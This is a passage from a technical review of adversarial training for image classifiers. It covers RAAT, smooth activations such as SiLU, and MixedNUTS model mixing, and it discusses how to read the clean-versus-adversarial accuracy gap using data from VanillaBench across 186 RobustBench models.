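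Wang and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between images and the network's internal representations of them. Adversarial training teaches the network to give the same answer for every permitted version of an image, and in practice it also pushes the network to represent them identically. Wang and colleagues would prefer the representation at every layer to change in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the predicted class stays the same. They also say that full perturbations near the decision boundary make the boundary needlessly complicated. However, Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary near images.

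The full method, RAAT, combines weaker perturbations for boundary images with a second penalty. RAAT makes two versions of each image by random cropping and flipping, attacks both, and blends the two attacked images. The penalty pushes the network's prediction on the blend toward the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked versions. On CIFAR-10, RAAT reached 83.69% clean and 47.94% adversarial accuracy with a ResNet-18, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for ordinary adversarial training. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy was almost unchanged (87.54% against 87.49%) and adversarial accuracy rose from 50.96% to 51.76%. These figures are averages of three runs. The improvements are small, but larger than the typical variation between runs of 0.2 to 0.4 points.

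### Smooth activation functions

Network design also affects how well adversarial training works. Most image classifiers use the activation function ReLU, max(0, x), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Adversarial training uses gradients to find adversarial examples, and these jumps can make the gradients misleading. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) replaced ReLU with smooth functions such as SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so that training could find harder adversarial examples and make better updates. A ResNet-50's adversarial accuracy on ImageNet rose from 33.0% to 42.3% and its clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points, which narrowed the gap by 8.4 points without extra computation.

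Later studies found smaller and less consistent benefits. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), SiLU improved results on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 points without extra images and 1.13 points with them, but other smooth functions did not reliably help. One possible reason for the difference is that the ImageNet experiments used a weak attack in training, which better gradients could improve more.

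Whether a smooth activation function improves robustness can depend on the training settings. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared activation functions after choosing a suitable weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Smooth functions mostly did no better than ReLU with basic adversarial training, but one of them, SiLU, gave a clear improvement with more advanced training.

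*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that smooth activation functions with high curvature can do worse than ReLU. This agrees with the decline that Yu, Su and Zhu measured in 2026 when the largest second derivative exceeded 10. But their best results were between 4 and 10. SiLU, the most widely used smooth function, has a largest second derivative of only 0.5, so it may not be the best one.

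### Combining a standard and a robust network

A standard network is more accurate on clean images and a robust network is more accurate under attack, so a combination of the two might keep both advantages. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the class probabilities of two networks that others have already trained:

(1 − α) · p_standard(x) + α · p_robust(x)

Rescaling the standard network's scores first gives its chosen class a probability of 1. When the two networks disagree, the robust network wins only if the probability it gives its own choice exceeds the probability it gives the standard network's choice by more than (1 − α)/α. For α = 0.6, this threshold is 0.67. If α were below 1/2, the threshold would exceed 1, and the standard network would always win.

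The method works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose the robust network misclassifies a clean photograph of a cat, giving "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.3. Its lead of 0.2 is below the threshold, so the standard network's correct answer stands. If an attack instead makes the standard network answer "dog", but the robust network still gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.05, the lead of 0.85 is above the threshold and the answer stays "cat". Bai and colleagues increase this difference in confidence, without further training either network, by transforming the robust network's scores with a function that has three adjustable parameters.

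On CIFAR-100, the combined model reached 83.08% clean and 41.80% adversarial accuracy. The best robust network without mixing was 7.86 points less accurate on clean images and 0.87 points more accurate on adversarial ones. The combined models reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% and 58.50% on ImageNet.

Rounding the standard network's probabilities to 0 and 1 removes its gradients, which could hide adversarial examples. Bai and colleagues therefore designed attacks that work around the rounding and used them alongside AutoAttack.

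### When a wider gap is the better result

On CIFAR-100, the combined model has a gap of 41.3 points, compared with 32.6 for the robust network alone. The combined model correctly classifies many more clean images than the robust network and almost as many attacked ones, but a comparison based only on the gap would favor the robust network.

The gap can widen even when clean and adversarial accuracy both rise. The table gives three examples, all for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255, with gaps calculated from the accuracies.

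| Change in training | Dataset | Clean | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES: squared error and clipping replace KL divergence (Pang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 81.47% → 83.75% | 49.14% → 49.57% | 32.3 → 34.2 |
| TRADES: RPAT added (Wang and Liu) | CIFAR-100 | 55.39% → 57.50% | 24.51% → 25.05% | 30.9 → 32.5 |
| Adversarial training: replaced by RAAT (*Robust Alignment*) | CIFAR-100 | 56.56% → 58.53% | 25.02% → 25.65% | 31.5 → 32.9 |

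If a network learns to classify a difficult image correctly but the boundary stays within ε of it, clean accuracy rises, adversarial accuracy doesn't, and the gap widens. This is common because images that a network has only just learned to classify tend to lie near its boundary. RPAT raised both accuracies in nine cases, and the gap widened in seven of them.

Dividing the gap by clean accuracy doesn't solve the problem. The result accurately measures the share of correctly classified images within ε of the boundary, but in the first row of the table it rises from 39.7% to 40.8% even though the second network classifies more images correctly in both tests. A smaller gap is clearly an improvement only if clean accuracy has not fallen.

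### The loss of clean accuracy across 186 models

The gap also doesn't measure how much clean accuracy a network loses through robust training. Bunzel measured this loss in *VanillaBench* (July 2026) for all 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard. He compared each model's clean accuracy with several baselines, including the best published standard model, the median standard model, and a standard model with the same or a similar design. The table shows average losses in percentage points. The average gap is calculated from his average accuracies.

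| Benchmark | Models | Average gap | Loss against best standard model | Against median standard model | Against matched design | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 34.1 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 34.5 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 26.4 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

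CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have nearly the same average gap under ℓ∞ attacks, but the average loss of clean accuracy is larger on CIFAR-100. It is nearly twice as large when the baseline is an exact match, and more than twice as large with every other baseline. The choice of baseline matters most on ImageNet, where the loss against the median standard model is about half the loss against the best one.

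Comparing robust and standard models of the same design comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training, but the matches are imperfect. Bunzel matched 184 models, but 94 of the matches are substitutes, such as WideResNet-40-8 for the larger WideResNet-70-16, because nobody had published a standard accuracy for the exact design. Only ten of the CIFAR-100 models have an exact match. Some robust models were also trained on extra images that were not used to train the matched standard models, which would make the measured loss of accuracy too small.

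Some robust models were more accurate on clean images than their matched baselines, by up to 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm and up to 0.39 points on ImageNet. These small margins are weak evidence that robust training improved clean accuracy, because the CIFAR-10 baselines in these cases are substitutes and Bunzel preferred original training recipes to improved ones for ImageNet.

The most robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average model. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten models with the highest adversarial accuracy have a mean clean accuracy 5.9 points below that of the best standard model, compared with 12.0 points for all 98 models. On CIFAR-100, the difference for the top ten is 21.2 points. The smallest loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 4.3 points, for a model that combines a standard and a robust network.

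These results come from Bunzel's tables, which are inconsistent with some of his figure captions. According to one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy below 64%, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. The models date from 2018 to 2024, so the averages describe the field's history better than its present state. The vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained in 2025 is 3.7 points less accurate than the best standard model on clean CIFAR-10 images, a smaller drop than that of any CIFAR-10 model in the 8/255 comparison.
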